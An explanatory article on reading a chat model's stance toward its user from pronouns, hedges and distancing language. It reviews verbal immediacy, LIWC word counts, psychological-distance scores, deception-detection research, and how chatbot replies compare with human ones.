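# Reading a chat model's stance toward its user from pronouns, hedges and distancing language

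## What pronouns, hedges and distancing language are taken to show

The wording of a message can reveal something about its author that the content does not. Since the 1960s, psychologists and communication researchers have counted small features of wording, such as how often a speaker uses "I" or "perhaps", to estimate how close the speaker feels to a listener or topic. Chat models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, use the same words, and anyone with transcripts can easily count them. The counts are much harder to interpret for a model, because a company has trained it to write in a particular way.

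Suppose a user asks a chat model whether to contact an estranged friend. The model might reply, "I think you should call her today. I can help you plan it." Or it might reply, "People in this position may find it useful to call." Both replies favour calling. The first uses "I" and "you", specifies a day and offers help. The second does none of these, and most readers would probably find it colder.

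Pronouns, hedges and distancing language are *markers*, countable features of wording that researchers take as signs of something about the speaker. Readers use them here to infer the reply's *stance toward the user*, the attitude it shows to the person addressed. A stance can be close or distant, engaged or disengaged, open or evasive.

### The markers

| Marker | Example in a reply about the friend | Usual reading |
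|---|---|---|
| First person singular | "I can help you plan it." | The speaker is present in the text |
| Second person | "You should call her." | The speaker is addressing the listener |
| Third person | "She may be waiting too." | Attention is on someone outside the exchange |
| "We" | "We can plan the call together." | Speaker and listener share something |
| Hedge, a word that weakens commitment | "Perhaps a short message is easier." | Doubt, caution or politeness |
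| Booster, a word that strengthens commitment | "She will definitely want to hear from you." | Confidence |
| Tense | "You were close" instead of "You are close" | Past and future put the matter further off |
| Passive voice | "A call could be made this week." | Nobody in particular acts |
| Generalising term | "People often regret waiting." | The case is one of many |
| Disclaimer, a model's denial or limiting of its own feelings or abilities | "As an AI, I don't have friendships." | The model keeps itself out of the matter |

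The markers overlap in ways the table doesn't show. "I think" in reply A is a hedge that contains a first-person pronoun, so it makes the speaker present in the text and also weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. The disclaimer in the last row also contains "I", so a program that treated "I" as a sign of presence would count it as one, even though the model is denying that it has a life of its own.

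"You" is harder to interpret. In *What “you” and “we” say about me*, a review of the psychology of pronouns, Orvell, Gelman and Kross (2022) separate several uses of the word: the ordinary "you" that addresses a listener, the "you" of self-talk, as when someone about to make a phone call mutters "you can do this", and the generic "you" that refers to people at large, as in "you never know until you ask". The generic use can present a private experience as a general truth. A program that counts the word treats all these uses as the same. "We" also varies in meaning in a chat model's replies. "We can plan the call" includes the user, while "we recommend calling" might speak for a company. Orvell and colleagues treat "we" as a sign that the speaker's perspective includes other people, but those people need not include the user.

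### Verbal immediacy

In *Language within language*, Wiener and Mehrabian (1968) proposed the theory that ties such wording to liking. They used the term *verbal immediacy* for wording that puts the speaker close to the listener or the subject. They assumed that people approach what they like and keep their distance from what they dislike, both physically and in their wording.

*Three Language Variables in Communication Research*, a 1979 review by Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, illustrates the idea with five sentences in order of falling immediacy. The first is "We certainly will enjoy the party." The second replaces "we" with "you and I". The third adds "I think" and changes "will" to "may". The fourth limits the enjoyment to the food and changes "the party" to "that party". The last is "I think you must enjoy the beef Wellington at that party with me", where the speaker's part in the enjoyment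 is mentioned only at the end and "must" makes the enjoyment close to a duty.

Immediacy depends on much more than pronouns. Bradac and colleagues also list tense, the order in which people and things are mentioned, the choice between "want" and "must" or "the" and "that", and whether two people do something jointly or one does it with the other. "Anna and I talked" is more immediate than "I talked with Anna", though the personal pronouns are identical. On this scale, "I think" and "should" reduce reply A's immediacy a little. Reply B's immediacy is reduced far more, because it uses "people in this position" instead of "you" and "may" makes the benefit uncertain.

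### How a program counts

Scoring immediacy by hand is slow, so most of the later research uses Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what share of a text's words fall into each of about 80 psychological and grammatical categories. According to *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010), the program came about after Pennebaker's group asked judges to rate hundreds of essays about emotional upheavals. The judges disagreed with each other even after training, reading sad stories made them sad, and the work was slow and expensive.

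LIWC looks up each word of a text in its dictionary and adds one to the tally for every category the word belongs to. In "It was a dark and stormy night", "it" counts as a function word, a pronoun and an impersonal pronoun, while "was" counts as a verb, an auxiliary verb and past tense. LIWC then divides each tally by the total number of words. Reply A has 13 words and two of them are "I", so its first-person singular rate is 15.4%. Reply B's rate is zero.

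Some categories, such as articles ("a", "an" and "the"), need no judgement. For others, such as emotion words, panels of three judges voted on each candidate word, and the majority decided whether it stayed on the list. Anyone using the program can see exactly what it counts, which was not possible with some earlier programs.

Tausczik and Pennebaker point out that LIWC ignores context. It files "mad" under anger even when someone is "mad about him", and it misses irony, sarcasm and idiom. They emphasize function words, such as pronouns and articles, partly because English has only about 500 of them, yet they make up around 55% of what people speak, hear and read. Function words also reflect how people communicate more than what they are communicating about, which makes them appealing for studying chat models too. A model asked about friendship must write about friendship, whatever its stance,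 but it has some choice in how it uses "I", "you" and "people".

### A score for psychological distance

*Psychological distance* is how far a speaker treats a person, event or feeling as removed from the self. The best worked-out way of counting it comes from research on psychotherapy. Nook, Hull and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic measures of psychological distance track symptom levels and treatment outcomes*, wanted to know whether clients of Talkspace, a therapy service that works mainly by text message, came to write about their troubles from further off as treatment went on. An earlier score had proved unsuitable because clients used more pronouns and verbs of every kind as the weeks passed. The new one therefore uses proportions. It has two halves:

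$$\text{social distance} = \frac{\text{you} + \text{we} + \text{he/she} + \text{they}}{\text{I} + \text{you} + \text{we} + \text{he/she} + \text{they}}$$

$$\text{temporal distance} = \frac{\text{past} + \text{future}}{\text{past} + \text{future} + \text{present}}$$

Each pronoun in the first formula stands for the count of all its forms, so the count for "I" includes "me" and "my". The second formula counts verbs by tense. The linguistic distance score is the unweighted average of the two results and runs from 0 (all "I", all present tense) to 1 (no "I", no present tense).

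Reply A has two "I", two "you" and one "her". The "it" at the end is impersonal, so it isn't counted. Three of the five personal pronouns are not "I", so social distance is 3/5, or 0.6. Every verb is in the present tense, so temporal distance is 0. The score is 0.3.

Reply B has no personal pronouns, so its social distance is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Nook and colleagues treat such messages as missing, and in the larger of their two datasets 11.2% of client messages dropped out because they lacked pronouns or verbs. That loss is tolerable in a study of therapy clients but serious in a study of chat models, because the most impersonal replies are the ones an investigator is looking for, and an average over a model's output would leave them out unnoticed.

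Small programming choices also affect the score. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs in Psychotherapy* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) reuses the score and gives the denominator of social distance only as total pronouns. A programmer who counted "it" would get 0 out of 1 for reply B, the lowest possible social distance, even though the sentence mentions neither speaker nor listener.

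The score is also unstable for short texts. Replacing "her" with the friend's name in reply A lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.25, though no reader would notice a difference. Nook and colleagues averaged all of a client's messages over about three weeks, and each message was about 80 words long.

An older score has the same name. Nook, Ahn and colleagues (2024) calculate it in *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures* from five LIWC categories: first-person singular pronouns, present-tense verbs, words like "should" and "would", articles, and words of more than six letters. They convert each rate to standard deviations above or below the average, reverse the sign of the first three, and take the mean. This score can be applied to reply B, which has no "I", no "should" and one long word ("position"), and B would score as more distant than A. But the five categories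 are not closely related. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the parts of a measure rise and fall together, was only 0.52.

Low alphas are normal for word counts. Tausczik and Pennebaker report an alpha of 0.14 for the three English articles, even though all three have the same function. A writer who has just used "an" has no particular reason to use "a" next.

Another approach is to have a reader, which can be a language model, rate the meaning. This gives a *judged score* rather than a *word-count score*. Abdou and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model an explanation of psychological distance and had it place each message on a five-step scale. They then averaged the steps, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, so an even split between steps 4 and 5 counts as 4.5.

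In one of the messages on which the two kinds of score disagreed most, a client (in paraphrase) called a job a tool and no part of "my identity". The word-count score for distance was the minimum, because the only personal pronoun was "my" and the verbs were in the present tense, but the language model rated the message as highly distanced. In another, a client wrote excitedly about a day at the gym and a film shoot with Mom, leaving out the "I" and using the past tense. This message got the maximum distance score from the word count and the minimum from the language model.

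### Distance from oneself and distance from the listener

The social half of the therapy score conflicts with verbal immediacy on the five party sentences. "We certainly will enjoy the party" has one personal pronoun, "we", and gets 1, the maximum distance. The version with "you and I" gets 1/2. The last three sentences each have two first-person singular pronouns and one "you", and get 1/3. The sentence that Bradac and colleagues rank as closest therefore gets the most distant score, and the scores only fall or stay level as their ranking moves toward greater distance.

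The two measures track different kinds of distance, so both can be correct. The therapy score measures distance from oneself. A client who moves from "I" to "you", "we" or "she" has shifted attention away from the self, which may be healthy in that setting. Verbal immediacy, applied to a conversation, measures distance from the listener, and "you" and "we" bring the listener in. These two words therefore count as more distance on the therapy score and less distance on verbal immediacy.

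The second distance is the one that matters for a chat model's stance toward its user. A reply such as "You should call her" has a social distance of 1 even though it addresses the user directly. Reply A's score of 0.3 is no easier to interpret. Nook and colleagues give the average number of each kind of pronoun and verb per client message, and dividing those averages yields roughly 0.32 for social distance and 0.35 for temporal distance, or about 0.33 overall. Reply A offers help to somebody else, yet it scores about the same as a typical message from a person writing about their own anxiety or depression. If the therapy score were applied to model transcripts, a high value would often mean the opposite of coldness.

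A speaker's *position* is what they commit to on a claim, which is separate from their attitude to the listener. "I'm so sorry, I know how much she meant to you, but I can't tell whether calling would help" expresses closeness to the user but takes no position. "Call her" takes a firm position but shows little warmth. Hedges and boosters mainly express position. Reply B's "may" could be an honest report that calling sometimes fails, and a careful adviser who cares about the user might well include it. Verbal immediacy doesn't separate position from attitude, because "may" and "I think" lower it whether the speaker doubts the facts or is reluctant to get involved. More hedging in a model's replies is therefore evidence about the model's positions, and a study needs separate evidence to draw conclusions about the model's attitude to the user.

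### Where a chat model's manner comes from

Unlike a person, who learns to use pronouns over a lifetime of talking to other people, a chat model learns to use them through training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, engineers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document in that document's style. It will tend to continue an advice column with warm sentences full of "you", and a health leaflet with phrases like "people in this position". Neither style is more the model's own than the other, and "I" in its output refers to whoever is narrating the text.

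In *post-training*, developers train the network further on example conversations and on ratings that people or other models give its replies, to make preferred replies more likely. This gives the model a *persona*, the character it presents to users. The business that deploys the model can then adjust the persona with written instructions that the user never sees, for example to be brief and formal.

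During a chat, the model is still continuing a document. The *chat template* is the formatting that marks which parts of the document are the user's and which are the model's, and including or omitting it can change how a model talks about itself. The program then usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce reply A one time and something closer to reply B the next.

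In people, state of mind plausibly affects pronoun use. According to Tausczik and Pennebaker, people in physical or emotional pain focus their attention on themselves and so say "I" more often. A model's rate of "I" might reflect something comparable inside the network, but it might also reflect what raters liked, what a deploying company asked for, or the register the user wrote in.

### What someone might infer, and what would justify it

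An investigator might hope to infer three things from the markers. The first is the persona that developers trained or instructed the model to adopt, such as a companion or a neutral reference tool. The second is *disengagement*, putting less into an exchange or seeking to end it. The third is *evasiveness*, avoiding a question or a commitment while appearing to respond. Reply B fits a model with a formal persona, one that was putting little into the conversation, or one that was avoiding responsibility for advice about a friendship. It also fits a model that wasn't being evasive and whose user asked, in general terms, what people do in such cases.

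Choosing between these readings is a question of *validity*, or how well a measure tracks what it is said to measure. A valid measure must agree with other measures of the same thing. Abdou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the word-count score and the language model's ratings of clients' messages. The two scores therefore share about 26% of their variation (0.51 squared), which is enough to show that they are related but far too little for one to replace the other. Abdou and colleagues did not check either score against human raters, who would be an imperfect standard anyway, given how Pennebaker's judges fared.

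A marker is also valid only if other causes of the same wording can be ruled out. Nook and colleagues acknowledge that greater distance in clients' messages might reflect better control of emotion, avoidance, or a better relationship with the therapist. Professional habit may also affect wording. Parrott (1994), in *Clarifying boundary conditions and extending the motives for nonimmediate language use*, found that more experienced physicians used more of certain kinds of non-immediate wording, including stock phrases, and that gender mattered too. This doesn't show that experienced physicians like their patients less. A chat model is more like the physician than the therapy client, because it speaks in a role it was trained for.

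A negative control, a case where the measure should find no effect, can help rule out rival causes. Abdou and colleagues also rated the distance in therapists' language and found no detectable relation to clients' symptoms, which makes it less likely that the link they found between clients' language and symptoms came from something the whole conversation shared. A comparable check for chat models would hold the user and the request constant and change only the required register. If an instruction to write formally moves the marker as much as supposed disengagement does, readers cannot use the marker to tell formality from disengagement.

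Predicting behaviour is the hardest requirement, because a marker can accompany a state at one moment and still fail to predict later behaviour. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024), the linguistic distance score of people's short personal narratives correlated weakly with their current depression (−0.16 and −0.11 in the two studies) and did not predict their later depression once current symptoms were taken into account. A chat model's later behaviour is at least easy to observe. An investigator can ask the follow-up question and see whether the model answers it, or give the model a way to end the conversation and see whether it does so more often after replies like B.

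## What the markers show in human speakers

Researchers have counted these markers in the language of people who were calming themselves down, people in therapy, people of different rank and people who were lying. In each case at least one marker becomes more or less frequent, but usually only slightly, and the same marker can change for unrelated reasons.

### Distance and emotion

Experiments give the best evidence because a researcher can test whether changing a person's state changes their wording, or the reverse. In 2024, Nook and colleagues reanalysed two experiments from 2017 that together tested both directions.

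In the first study, 217 people typed their thoughts while looking at 60 pictures online for 30 seconds each. Some pictures were neutral and others unpleasant. For one set of unpleasant pictures, participants had to reinterpret the scene so that it bothered them less, a technique called *reappraisal*. After every picture, they rated how bad they felt from 1 to 7.

Participants' wording became more distant when they were reappraising, as measured by a score that combines five LIWC categories, even though nobody had told them to change it. Those whose wording shifted most also tended to reduce their bad feelings most. The standardized coefficient was 0.28, so someone whose shift was one standard deviation above average was, on average, 0.28 standard deviations more successful at reappraisal. This is a respectable result for a word count, but it leaves more than 90% of the differences in success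 unexplained.

In the second experiment, another 464 people wrote about pictures, following a cue above each one. The cue told one group whether to use or avoid "I", another whether to use or avoid the present tense, and the rest whether to write as if they were at the scene or far away from it. Writing without "I" weakened people's reactions to unpleasant pictures, so word choice can affect emotions as well as reflect them.

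People who had to avoid "I" also used fewer present-tense verbs, and people who had to avoid the present tense used fewer "I"s. Avoiding "I" also raised the average abstractness of the writing from 3.31 to 3.50, on a scale where verbs for specific visible actions ("walks") count as 1 and nouns count as 5. Fewer "I"s, fewer present-tense verbs and more nouns in a chat model's replies may therefore be one piece of evidence rather than three.

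Nook and colleagues could not tell why the markers are correlated. Avoiding "I" might make people think about a scene from a greater psychological distance, or English grammar might just leave them with more abstract wording. If grammar is the cause, any system that writes fluent English would show the same pattern, even if it had no psychological distance to express.

Subject matter also affected the scores. In the first experiment, writing about unpleasant pictures scored 3.46 for abstractness when people responded naturally and 3.51 when they were reappraising, while writing about neutral pictures scored 3.56. Switching from unpleasant to neutral pictures made twice as much difference as reappraising. Perhaps people write more abstractly when they're calm, but Nook and colleagues also point out that pictures of coloured pencils may prompt more abstract language than pictures of burning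 cars. Comparing chat transcripts on different topics would raise the same problem.

### Therapy clients and their therapists

Abdou and colleagues looked for the link between distance and emotion outside the laboratory, in messages that 3,727 Talkspace clients sent to their therapists. The clients filled in questionnaires about depression and anxiety roughly every three weeks. Abdou and colleagues compared each result with the average distance of the messages the client had written since the previous questionnaire.

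Clients who wrote more distantly than other clients had milder symptoms (standardized coefficient −0.21). Clients also tended to have milder symptoms in periods when they wrote more distantly than usual, but this association was weaker (−0.06). Distance explained about 3% of the variation in symptoms between clients and 1.5% within clients, so a therapist could tell very little about how a client was doing from distance alone.

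Those figures are for the judged score. The word-count score was more weakly related to symptoms, although within clients the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. When Abdou and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge instead of the 70-billion-parameter version, the effects became inconsistent and often disappeared.

The two scores can differ completely for a single message. One client (in paraphrase) reported feeling oddly detached, as if watching their own life from outside. This plainly describes psychological distance, but the word-count score was zero because the client used only "I", "me" and "my" and wrote in the present tense.

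The judged score may have its own bias. It was lower for messages with more emotion words, especially negative ones. The lower scores could be correct, since a person absorbed in a feeling has little distance from it, but the language model might also have scored a calm tone as distance. Abdou and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and suggest testing the model on messages that are distanced but emotionally neutral. A judge of chat transcripts with the same bias would rate a calm, helpful reply as distant.

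An assistant's role in a conversation is closer to the therapist's than to the client's. Abdou and colleagues also had the language model rate 273,208 messages from 1,359 therapists on how distanced the therapist's own language was and on how far the message encouraged the client to take a more distanced view of their problems.

The therapists' own distance, the negative control mentioned earlier, had coefficients close to zero both within therapist-client pairs (0.006) and between pairs (−0.016). The therapists' encouragement of distance, however, was related to clients' symptoms, with a coefficient of −0.16 within pairs. It explained about 9% of the variation in symptoms, roughly six times as much as the clients' own distance explained within clients.

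The messages that scored high on encouragement and low on distance were warm and direct. In one, again paraphrased, a therapist asks the client to picture their unhappiness as a wave and to surf it without trying to block it or hold on to it. That message is full of "I" and "you". Messages with the opposite pattern were matter-of-fact remarks about other people, such as an observation that two of them seemed to share a perspective. Better outcomes were associated with what the therapist invited the client to do, and counting pronouns would miss that or even lead to the opposite conclusion.

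The study is correlational, and therapists may find it easier to encourage a wider view in clients who are already improving. The null result shows only that a therapist could write in a distanced way without the client doing noticeably worse. Nobody measured how the therapists felt about their clients, so the result doesn't show whether a helper's wording is connected with the helper's attitude.

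### Rank

People also say "I" less, and "we" and "you" more, when they outrank the person they're talking to. Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014), in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies*, found this consistently across five studies. In the first, they randomly appointed leaders in groups of four making a decision. In the next two, pairs of people worked on a task or chatted to get to know each other. The fourth study used the emails of nine people who reported the relative status of their correspondents, and the fifth used 40 letters by soldiers in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

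Leaders in the first study were chosen at random, so the result can't be explained only by people who say "I" less being more likely to be promoted. Kacewicz and colleagues suggest that people of lower rank attend more to themselves, while people of higher rank attend more to others. An employee might write, "I was wondering if I could move my deadline", and the manager might reply, "You can have until Friday, but we need the figures first."

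The manager's reply has no "I", like a message from someone who has gained distance from their troubles, but there is no reason to think the manager has calmed down. A low rate of "I" can come from seniority or from emotional distance, and telling which requires knowledge of the situation. The email study also shows that rank depends on the relationship. The same person can be senior in one exchange and junior in the next, so their average rate of "I" over all their emails would hide the effect. An assistant that offers its services in every conversation might seem deferential because it uses "I" often, even if "I can help" is simply how people make offers.

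### Lying

Liars are commonly thought to hedge, and to avoid "I" because they want to dissociate themselves from what they're saying. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) did much to make the idea about "I" influential. It reported five experiments in which people lied or told the truth about their opinions and, in one case, about a mock crime. Liars used fewer first-person pronouns, and a classifier based on LIWC categories sorted 61% of the texts correctly, or 67% when the topic was held constant, compared with 50% for guessing.

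*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies, including those five, in which software counted words in true and deceptive accounts. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) gives the results for each marker. The effect size in the table below is the marker's average rate in true accounts minus its average rate in deceptive ones, divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means that truth-tellers used the marker more.

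| Marker | Studies | Effect size (95% interval) | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 22 | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.00) | No reliable difference |
| "We", "us", "our" | 22 | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | No reliable difference |
| All first-person pronouns | 22 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) | True accounts |
| Second-person pronouns | 21 | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.02) | Lies |
| Third-person pronouns | 26 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | Lies |
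| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 19 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.20) | True accounts |
| Words of certainty ("always", "never") | 18 | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.01) | No reliable difference |
| Present-tense verbs | 16 | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.09) | No reliable difference |
| Passive voice | 11 | 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.18) | No reliable difference |
| Generalising terms ("everybody") | 4 | −0.37 (−0.79 to 0.05) | No reliable difference |

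On average, liars and truth-tellers don't reliably differ in how often they use "I", the best-known marker, but individual studies disagree strongly. In one study, liars used "I" one standard deviation more than truth-tellers, while in another they used it 0.61 standard deviations less. Liars used fewer first-person pronouns overall, as expected, but only after Hauch removed a study of children whose invented stories contained far more of these pronouns than their true ones.

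Some of the disagreement seems to come from the situation. Liars used "I" less than truth-tellers when describing something unpleasant (0.27) and more when the subject was neutral (−0.25). They used it less in conversation with another person (0.34) and more when nobody was responding to them (−0.22). Hauch found only two studies of "I" in computer-mediated conversation, the setting closest to a chat with a model, and their combined effect was about zero (−0.04). Each of these comparisons rests on a few studies that also differ in other ways, so the reasons for the reversals are uncertain. Still, anyone using "I" as a sign of lying would need to know which direction to expect in that situation.

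Hauch found slightly fewer tentative words in lies, contrary to both the popular idea that liars hedge more and Hauch's own prediction. One possible reason is that liars know hedging sounds weak and try to appear firm. Another is that people remembering something real tend to admit gaps in their memory. In *Cues to Deception*, an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues (2003), truth-tellers did admit to forgetting things more often than liars (an effect of 0.42, from five studies).

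DePaulo and colleagues also found that liars *seemed* more uncertain to people who saw or heard them, with an effect of 0.30. The popular idea may therefore be partly right, since listeners may pick up uncertainty from a liar's voice or manner even when the liar's words are no more tentative than anyone else's. A reader of chat transcripts has only the words. Liars did hedge more in some studies, including ten Brinke and Porter's study of statements from real criminal cases, which Hauch mentions. On average, though, a hedge in a human account is very weak evidence of honesty.

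Lies were also shorter than true accounts (0.24), and they contained fewer words that mark distinctions, such as "but", "except" and "without" (also 0.24). Hauch attributes both differences to the mental effort of inventing a story and keeping it consistent while telling it, which leaves less capacity for detail. The difference in length was 0.33 for handwritten accounts and 0.10 for typed ones, perhaps because people can revise what they type. In a study by Derrick and colleagues that recorded keystrokes, liars used the delete and backspace keys more than truth-tellers. Some of the evidence of effort may have been in the drafts rather than the final text.

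Someone can evade a question without saying anything false. *Information manipulation theory*, which McCornack proposed in 1992, covers both evasion and lying. It treats deception as a breach of what listeners expect from a conversation, so a speaker can mislead by saying too little, changing the subject or being vague, as well as by saying something untrue. The passive voice ("mistakes were made") is a plausible sign of evasion, but its use did not differ between lies and true accounts. Generalising terms ("everybody does it") are another plausible sign, but the four studies of them had only 93 accounts in total. Most of these studies compared true accounts with false ones, so they contain little direct evidence about people who simply didn't answer.

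### What a small effect means for one text

Suppose the rates of first-person pronouns in true and deceptive accounts follow two bell curves of the same width, with the average for true accounts 0.14 standard deviations higher. The curves would almost coincide. Given one true account and one lie, a program that picked the one with more first-person pronouns as the true one would be right about 54% of the time. If it judged accounts one by one, and half were lies, it would be right about 53% of the time with the best possible cut-off.

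In most settings, fewer than half of all texts are lies. If one in ten is a lie and a text's rate of first-person pronouns is one standard deviation below average, the probability that the text is a lie rises from 10% to about 11%, which is too small a change to justify doing anything differently.

A program can combine many markers, as Newman and colleagues did to tell lies from truths with 61% accuracy. People judging without a program were right 54% of the time in a meta-analysis Hauch cites, which covered more than 24,000 judgments. Small effects can still be useful for comparing averages over thousands of texts, but only if the groups are alike in topic, setting and length. Otherwise a difference of 0.14 could easily come from one of those factors instead.

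### Lies that contain true statements

Most deception studies compare descriptions of something real with descriptions of something invented, so the texts differ in content as well as honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tried to separate the two by defining deception by what the writer believes. By this definition, someone who believes the Earth is flat is honest when arguing that it's flat and deceptive when arguing that it's round.

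Velutharambath and colleagues collected three sets of short persuasive texts, which they call DEFABEL. For the first, German speakers argued for a claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed it. A weakness of this design is that people may talk themselves into a claim by arguing for it. For the other two sets, one German and one English, participants first chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed their choice and gave a reason. They then wrote one text for their belief and one against it, in random order. The researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

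None of the linguistic features tested, including pronouns and hedges, had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three sets. Four older English collections showed significant correlations, but these were weak and inconsistent. In a collection of opinions on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, "I" and "we" correlated with honesty and "they" with deception. LIWC's composite measure of "authenticity" correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions and with deception in two others, one of everyday statements and one of people's plans for the week. Classifiers that did well on the opinion texts were close to chance on DEFABEL, which suggests that they had learned patterns specific to a collection rather than a general sign of lying.

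The DEFABEL result is compatible with the small effects Hauch found. An effect size of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. In the English set of 804 texts, a correlation of 0.07 would barely pass an ordinary significance test and would fail the stricter threshold used here to allow for testing many features. DEFABEL can't rule out tendencies that small, but it makes it unlikely that badly designed studies have hidden a strong general marker of deception.

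DEFABEL also covers an unusual kind of deception. Its participants argued for a position because a researcher had asked them to, on subjects few people care about, such as camels' humps. Debaters do much the same, and we don't usually call it lying. People with something to hide might write differently. But the artificial set-up is useful for comparison with a chat model, which also often argues for a position on request.

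Judging the meaning didn't help either. Velutharambath and colleagues asked several language models whether each author was being deceptive, and with a simple prompt the models called most DEFABEL texts honest. The models' explanations often relied on whether the claims were factually correct, although the prompt instructed them to give more weight to intention. Larger models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, were not much better. The best models are now well ahead of these, so the findings are weaker evidence about judging meaning today than about counting words, a method that hasn't changed.

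Another difficulty is that liars mostly tell the truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had about a thousand people write a true account of something that had happened to them, such as a job interview or a speeding fine, and a second version with lies that would gain them something, such as a claim that someone else was driving. The participants then marked the false parts. A typical deceptive version was two-thirds true, and many of the lies drew on the writer's experiences from other occasions.

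The two versions differed very little in their language. Loconte and Kleinberg fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to tell them apart, and it reached 64% accuracy. Dilution probably explains part of the difficulty. If a marker changes only in the false third of a text, its rate over the whole text changes by only a third as much. For the same reason, a score for a whole reply might not register that the reply evades one question in the middle of several useful paragraphs.

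Texts labelled truthful may not be entirely true. Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote honest or dishonest opinions about their friends and then marked what was false. The false parts made up about 37% of the dishonest texts and 29% of the supposedly honest ones. If this is typical, researchers who compare lies with truths are often comparing two mixtures, which would make any real difference look smaller.

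### Other languages and cultures

Hauch and colleagues pooled 44 studies, 40 of which used English texts. English requires a pronoun in most sentences, so a reader can see whether the speaker chose "I" or something else. In Spanish, the verb form already shows who is acting and speakers often leave the pronoun out, so a low count of "yo" ("I") may reflect ordinary grammar.

Culture can also reverse what a marker indicates. Hauch reports a study by Taylor and colleagues in which white British participants used first-person pronouns most when telling the truth, while North African participants used them most when lying. According to research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues, liars tend to use the first person less in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones. One proposed explanation is that speakers in collectivistic cultures refer to themselves to preserve social harmony,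 not because they are focusing on themselves. Pooling the two groups could give an average effect near zero even if the marker distinguished lies from truth in each group.

People speaking in a second language may also be mistaken for liars. Speaking it takes extra effort, which makes their accounts simpler and less detailed, and Velutharambath and colleagues note that these accounts can resemble deceptive ones even when they're true.

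The evidence on emotional distance has the same limitation. Nook (2023), in *The Promise of Affective Language for Identifying and Intervening on Psychopathology*, notes that the main experiments used English speakers in Western settings, and lists other cultures and languages as still to be tested. He also lists third variables, which could cause both the distant wording and the better mental health. Counts of emotion words have similar problems. Nook mentions a study of Facebook posts in which such counts didn't match how people said they felt, and gives the example of friends who use negative words but are in a good mood because they enjoy criticizing a bad film.

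### What the human evidence supports

Taken at face value, these studies support cautious statements about averages. If English speakers' wording changes over many messages in a familiar setting, that can be a reason to look for a change in the speaker. The wording doesn't show what changed, because feelings, mental effort and rank can all affect the same words.

These modest inferences are reasonable because each has an explanation that fits what we know about people. Someone in distress focuses on themselves, a liar has to remember an invented story, and a junior employee is conscious of the impression they're making. Applying the markers to a chat model requires a counterpart to the relevant explanation, such as a state inside the model that changes its use of "I" in the way distress changes a person's. Without one, a correlation found in people is no reason to expect the same correlation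 in a model, even when the model's sentences are indistinguishable from a person's.

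## Chatbot text compared with human text, and how readers take it

A count of "I" or "perhaps" in a single reply is hard to interpret unless the investigator knows how often the model normally uses those words. Several research groups have measured these rates, some by giving people and models the same task. Almost all the chat models they studied date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the exact rates are out of date. The reasons for the differences between models and people are more likely to still hold.

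### Ordinary rates of pronouns and hedges

For *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (2025), Saha, Jain and De Choudhury collected 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit and 138,758 replies from other members. They had GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B reply to the same posts, then ran LIWC on all the replies. The table shows each category's share of all words.

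| Category | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3.1 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 5.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| "We", "us", "our" | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| "You", "your" | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Tentative words | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Words of certainty | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Words about the past | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

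People used "I" more than three times as often as GPT-4-Turbo, mainly because forum members told their own stories, such as whether an antidepressant worked for them. When a user asked for experiences, GPT-4-Turbo replied that as an AI it had none, then listed benefits and side effects. It had no medical history to report, so its low rate of "I" is poor evidence of coldness. It also addressed the user as "you" more often than people did.

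Saha and colleagues point out that the models' pronouns resemble those of people who outrank their listener. Giving advice is a simpler explanation than the models placing themselves above the user, since advice uses "you" a lot. The resemblance is also only partial, because higher-ranking people use "we" more, and the models here used it much less.

The therapy score for psychological distance would hide most of this, because it averages two large changes that mostly cancel out. Applied to the average rates, it gives about 0.37 for people and 0.45 for GPT-4-Turbo, a modest difference. (This is approximate, because LIWC's time categories stand in for verb tense.) The social half of the score is 0.45 for people and 0.77 for the model, which uses "I" less often. The temporal half is 0.29 for people and 0.13 for the model, because the model seldom writes about the past.

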